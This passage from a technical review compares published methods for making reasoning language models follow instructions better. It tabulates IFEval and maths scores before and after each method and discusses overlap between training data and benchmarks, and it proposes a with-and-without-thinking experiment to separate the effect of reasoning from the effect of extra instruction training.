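The merged model answered correctly and followed the instructions on 86 of the 420 prompts, up from 53 for the reasoning model. But the ordinary instruction-tuned model did so on 83, so merging offers little advantage to a user who needs both. All three models are close to the share expected if correctness and compliance were independent, which suggests that a correct answer was about as likely to comply as a wrong one.

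### Compliance and maths before and after

The table compares the four methods. IFEval scores for the first three use prompt-level loose accuracy. The maths scores are averages over six benchmarks for RAIF and RAIN-Merging but over two years of AIME for Ren and colleagues, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Starting model | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
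|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIF | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 70.1 | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| RAIF | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.0 | 57.7 | 45.6 | 38.4 |
| RAIF | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.8 | 71.4 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| Light-IF | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.6 | 88.5 | – | – |
| Light-IF | Qwen3-32B | 87.1 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 | 83.9 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Ren and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 | 71.7 | 45.0 | 43.0 |
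| RAIN-Merging | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| RAIN-Merging | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.4 | 76.7 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| RAIN-Merging | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.5 | 77.3 | 68.0 | 75.7 |

RAIF improved maths performance in ordinary models but reduced it in models that already reasoned well. Qin and colleagues give two likely reasons: maths made up a smaller share of the training than in the training of specialised maths models, and responses were limited to about 4,000 tokens. Under that limit, a model used to long reasoning traces may have learned to stop too early.

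RAIN-Merging improved maths scores at every model size. Huang and colleagues suggest that following instructions better also improves the chain of thought. Another possibility is that the merged models more often finished their reasoning or gave the result in a form the scorer could read. Checking the original models' wrong answers for missing or unreadable results would help separate these explanations.

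Light-IF reports some of the highest IFEval scores but no maths results. Narrow training can weaken other skills, so the model may have become worse at tasks that the tests did not cover.

The IFEval gains are also weak evidence of better performance on unfamiliar instructions. RAIF trains on IFEval's own 25 constraint types, Light-IF and Ren and colleagues train on many of them, and RAIN-Merging calibrates on IFEval prompts. ComplexBench also overlaps with Ren and colleagues' training data, since both include length limits and required keywords, although Ren and colleagues describe the constraints as entirely different.

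IFBench is a better test. Light-IF's gain on it was large, and RAIF raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average from 17.5 to 23.8. RAIF also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average from 30.8 to 32.1, but that gain is small enough to be chance.

### Separating better reasoning from more instruction training

All four methods give a model more training in following instructions, directly or through merged weights. A model might improve because it has learned to avoid commas or count paragraphs, whether or not it reasons first. None of the four studies isolated the effect of reasoning by training two copies of a model on the same prompts with the same rewards, one with a reasoning trace and one without.

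Wu and colleagues did make such a comparison for general chat in an earlier study, *Thinking LLMs* (first posted in 2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write several thoughts and responses to each prompt. A judge scored only the responses, and training favoured the thoughts that led to better responses. The trained model won 52.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, while a model trained the same way without thoughts won 48.4%. Trained reasoning therefore seems to help, but most of the gain came without it, since the untrained model had won only about 25%. AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, not whether the answer meets explicit constraints.

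Qwen3's last training stage allows a rough comparison of constraint following with and without thinking. It raised Qwen3-32B's IFEval score by 6.6 points with thinking on and 4.8 with it off. Most of the improvement therefore appeared even when the model wrote no reasoning trace, although practice in one mode may have helped the other.

RAIN-Merging also suggests that compliance can rise without much change in the reasoning. On IFEval, a language model rated the coherence of the reasoning traces at 4.58 out of 5 before merging and 4.61 after, while compliance rose by almost 8 points. Coherence is only a partial measure of the reasoning, though, because a trace can be coherent without checking any of the constraints.

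Light-IF would suit the missing comparison, since Qwen3 can already answer with thinking off. Researchers could test the trained model in both modes, then train another copy with thinking off throughout. If the second copy did as well on IFBench, previewing and checking would not be needed to explain the gain. If it did much worse, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned to reason usefully about its instructions.
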